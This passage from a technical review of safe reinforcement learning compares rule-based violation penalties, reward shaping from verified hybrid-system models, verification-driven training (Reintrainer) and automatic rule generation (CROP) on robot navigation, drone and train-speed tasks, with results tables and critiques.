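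Sampling error matters when the violation is close to zero. If a policy makes the forbidden choice in 1 per cent of the region, 100 random samples will all miss it 37 per cent of the time, just as a batch of 100 episodes often contains no crash. More samples are easy to collect, unlike more crashes, but they can't prove that the violation is zero. If none of 10,000 points breaks the rule, the true share could still be as high as about 0.03 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

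The violation value gives every part of the region the same weight, so even an exact value is not a probability of crashing. The rule about obstacles in front lets the ten other laser readings take any values between 0 and 1, including combinations that would never occur in a real room. A policy could have a high violation because of inputs it will never receive, or a low one even though it makes the forbidden choice in the few situations that occur often.

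### Navigation and drone experiments

Marchesini and colleagues trained a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to reach random targets without a map in rooms four metres wide, some with fixed obstacles and others with moving ones. In the harder versions, the robot could drive through obstacles, so it could earn more reward by taking unsafe short cuts. The robot had three written rules, for obstacles in front, on the left and on the right, and the algorithm generated another rule after a collision.

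They compared the violation penalty with ordinary PPO, with PPO that loses reward for each collision, and with a Lagrangian version of PPO. The Lagrangian agent's cost limit was the average cost of the agent with the collision penalty. These are the results in a larger room that none of the agents had trained in, for the best policy from each of ten training runs:

| Method | Targets reached | Cost from collisions |
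|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 |
| PPO with collision penalty | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 |
| PPO with violation penalty | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 |

The violation penalty led to fewer collisions and more targets reached than the collision penalty. The Lagrangian agent was about as safe but reached only a third as many targets. It met its cost limit most of the time during training, but it did not learn to navigate effectively among moving obstacles.

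Part of the advantage comes from the rules, which tell the agent which action is dangerous near which obstacle. The other agents did not have this information. It is also unclear how early the penalty was applied. The algorithm as written applies it whenever the robot is inside a rule's region, but in the description of the experiments, the collision signal is the trigger. If only collisions triggered the check, the penalty carried more information than an indicator cost but came no earlier.

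An exact check of the trained policies gave a more modest result. With fixed obstacles, violations of the three rules totalled 1.11 for the new method and 1.21 for both the collision penalty and the Lagrangian agent. Differences on individual rules were mostly smaller than the variation between training runs. The policies trained with the violation penalty still drove forward in 23 per cent of the region where the rule forbids it. With moving obstacles, the totals were 0.31 for the new method, 0.44 for the collision penalty and 0.37 for the Lagrangian agent.

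Another experiment used one standard benchmark task, in which a simulated drone has to fly fast within limits. Rules for a drone are hard to write by hand, so this agent used only rules generated after unsafe steps. The Lagrangian agent struggled to stay within its cost limit of 20, and the agent with the violation penalty had the best balance of reward and cost. These results come from a single task, so they are weak evidence for a claim about locomotion in general.

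### What a fixed penalty gives up

This method is an alternative to Lagrangian training and has no cost critic, multiplier or budget. Marchesini and colleagues give several reasons for leaving them out. A cost critic has to see many unsafe states before its predictions are useful. It also suits a cost that stays the same during training, but the violation changes whenever the policy does. Constraints can hamper exploration, while a penalty leaves every policy available and may not change which one is best. They concede that the best policy does change in navigation, where a safe robot has to drive around obstacles.

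They also suggest that the violation plays a role similar to the multiplier's. Both tend to fall as the policy becomes safer, but the violation does not depend on the budget. In the test room, the agent with the violation penalty had a cost of 17.9. That would be too many collisions for a budget of 10, while under a budget of 40 the agent would probably have missed targets by being safer than required. To meet a particular budget, the designer would have to give the penalty a weight and adjust it by trial and error, and Spoor and colleagues found that the best fixed weight depends heavily on the task.

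A designer could keep the budget by multiplying the violation by λ and updating λ from measured collisions, as RADPO does with its reachability score. Marchesini and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Rewards from a verified speed controller

In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch derive rules from a hybrid systems model instead of a designer's intuition. Such a model combines a controller's discrete decisions with the continuous motion that follows them. Their example is a train protection system that overrides the driver when the train is too close to the start of a lower speed limit. After a theorem prover verifies the model, a tool called ModelPlex turns it into a formula that checks whether a proposed acceleration agrees with the model.

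The formula requires full braking once the distance to the lower limit is no more than

S = (v² − w²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT).

Here v is the current speed, w the lower speed limit, A the strongest acceleration, B the strongest braking and T the time until the controller can react. The first term is the distance needed to slow from v to w. The second adds distance in case the controller accelerates once more before it can react.

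The check gives only a yes or no, so Qian and Mitsch replace each comparison in the formula with the margin by which it holds or fails. Where the formula joins conditions with "and", they take the smallest margin, and where it joins them with "or", they take the largest. Consider a vehicle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) in an 80 km/h zone that is approaching a 40 km/h zone. In their simulation A and B are 3 metres per second squared and T is 0.1 seconds, so S is about 50.1 metres. Their definitions then give these margins:

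| Distance to the 40 km/h zone | Action | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Coast | 2.2 |
| 50 m | Coast | −0.1 |
| 40 m | Coast | −3.0 |
| 40 m | Brake at half strength | −1.5 |
| 40 m | Brake fully | 10.1 |

A negative margin lowers the reward, so the warning starts about 50 metres before the vehicle could break the lower limit. The table also shows a difficulty with the method, which is that margins can have different units. The margin of −0.1 is in metres, because the vehicle is slightly too close, while the margin of −3.0 is in metres per second squared, because it is the difference between coasting and full braking. Qian and Mitsch therefore let the designer rescale individual margins, for example to make speeding count for more.

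Agents trained with SAC had to drive as fast as possible within changing speed limits. Training took about 3,000 epochs to converge with the standard reward, which penalizes speeding directly, and 1,250 with the penalty from the formula. However, the two agents used different learning rates, so the new reward may not explain the difference. The agents trained with the formula generally stayed further below the limit, and the agent trained with the standard reward scored highest by the standard measure.

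Although the model was verified, some trained agents still broke a speed limit when the next limit was lower than the current one, which is the situation the protection system is designed to handle. Qian and Mitsch suggest stronger penalties or a shield on top of the learned policy.

Another test used a deliberately altered specification, whose formula favoured reaching the posted speed by the end of a zone over respecting it from the start. With extra weight on speed, the agent approached 80 km/h just as the 80 km/h zone ended and then broke the 40 km/h limit. The theorem prover can confirm that a model has the specified property, but not that the property is the right one to specify.

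Another experiment used the margin as a potential, adding only its change from one step to the next to the reward. This agent did not violate the altered specification. The description suggests that the potential difference replaced the speeding penalty. If so, the shaping theorem would guarantee only that shaping preserves the best policy for a reward with no speeding penalty, which would not explain why the agent complied.

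### Exact checks between rounds of training

Exact verification becomes computationally practical if it is done only occasionally. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents Reintrainer, which alternates between training the policy and checking it. Training ends when the policy performs well and the verifier has proved that it satisfies every rule.

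If a rule fails, Reintrainer searches for the strictest version that the network does satisfy. Suppose the output should be above 0 for all positive inputs, but the verifier can only confirm that it is above −5. The gap is then 5, and if it falls to 2 in the next round, the policy is improving. During training, the agent loses more reward for breaking a rule deep inside its region than near the edge, and the penalty shrinks as the gap closes. A refinement called density gives more weight to inputs that strongly affect the network's output.

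On six small control tasks, the verifier proved that every final policy trained with Reintrainer satisfied the required rule. Policies from ordinary training failed this check on three of the tasks. Such a proof is stronger evidence than finding few violations in sampled runs, but it covers only the final policy. On a pendulum task, Reintrainer broke the rule 400 times during training, compared with 68 for the ordinary algorithm.

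The pendulum was also the task for an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Yang and colleagues trained 20 policies with each form of penalty. Rewards closer to zero are better:

| Penalty for breaking the rule | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | −146.5 ± 7.4 |
| Fixed amount | −153.7 ± 6.9 |
| Sum of distances to the region's edges | −152.9 ± 10.6 |
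| Normalised distance | −148.6 ± 10.4 |
| Normalised distance with density | −151.9 ± 9.7 |
| Normalised distance with density and gap | −144.8 ± 9.6 |

Adding density lowered the average reward by 3.3, but that drop is about as large as its standard error, so it could be chance. Yang and colleagues think the training was too short for density to help. The agent starts learning only after 10,000 steps and can be good by step 17,000, so the early density values describe an untrained network. The improvement from adding the gap is more convincing, at a little over twice its standard error, though the full method is not clearly better than no penalty.

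The ablation measures reward but does not settle the question of safety, because ordinary training already satisfied the pendulum rule. It still suggests caution about elaborate danger scores, since a score that depends on the network's sensitivity can be meaningless early in training, when the agent most needs guidance.

Yang and colleagues argue that their penalty does not change which policy is best. They treat the penalty as approximately a potential difference after the algorithm has spread it over neighbouring steps. They did not spread it on the pendulum, so the argument does not apply to the ablation. They mention that the same quantities could serve as costs in a CMDP but did not try this.

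### A missing rule looks like perfect behaviour

All of these methods give zero penalty to a policy that follows every rule, even if the rules miss a danger. Suppose the cart's designer forbids only speeding up within five metres of the wall. A cart that coasts from (12, 4) into the wall never breaks this rule, because it enters the region at (4, 4) and keeps coasting. The violation stays at zero until the crash, and exact verification would confirm this. An indicator cost would at least record the crash.

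Such gaps occurred in the fixed-obstacle rooms, where Marchesini and colleagues found that on average fewer than one of their written rules covered each unsafe state, so some unsafe states had no rule. Mistakes in writing a rule can be just as misleading. An earlier tool, whiRL, had reported a proof that a learned controller for internet traffic would not keep its sending rate up indefinitely while losing many packets. When Yang and colleagues rechecked the controller, their verifier rejected that property. The whiRL researchers confirmed that their published result was a mistake, which Yang and colleagues trace to an incorrect encoding of the property.

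*Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) uses a method called CROP to generate a rule automatically after each failure. After a collision, CROP defines a small region next to the robot's previous state and forbids the action the robot took there. If two rules for the same action are similar, CROP merges them into one rule whose region contains both.

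They compared CROP with agents that used written rules only, a collision penalty or Lagrangian PPO. The first two columns show results in an unfamiliar room. The last is the exact violation, averaged over five written rules and both training settings:

| Method | Targets reached | Cost from collisions | Exact violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| Written rules only | 8.2 | 84.9 | 0.37 |
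| CROP | 8.8 | 1.8 | 0.34 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.43 |

The agent trained with written rules broke them less than the agent trained with the collision penalty did, but its collision cost was 35 times as high. This may be because the robot could get stuck inside obstacles, where the rules may not have applied. The result varied widely between training runs, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss.

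CROP's rules cover failures that the designer did not foresee, but CROP can create each rule only after a failure, so it loses the main advantage of a written specification. It also deletes its rules at the start of every episode to keep their number manageable, and it computes the penalty only on unsafe steps. The agent therefore gets no warning before a collision, only a more informative penalty afterwards.

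Blaming the last action can also produce the wrong rule. A cart that brakes fully from (6, 4) reaches (1, 2) and then hits the wall while still braking. CROP would respond by adding a rule against braking near (1, 2), although braking was the best action available and the mistake came earlier. The approach suits a slow robot that can turn away at the last moment, because its last action is usually the mistake. For a vehicle with a long stopping distance, one would first need to determine which earlier action made the crash unavoidable.

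Keeping the recorded crashes in the multiplier update would be a simpler way to expose a missing rule. If λ keeps rising while the violation stays near zero, the agent is failing in ways the specification does not cover.
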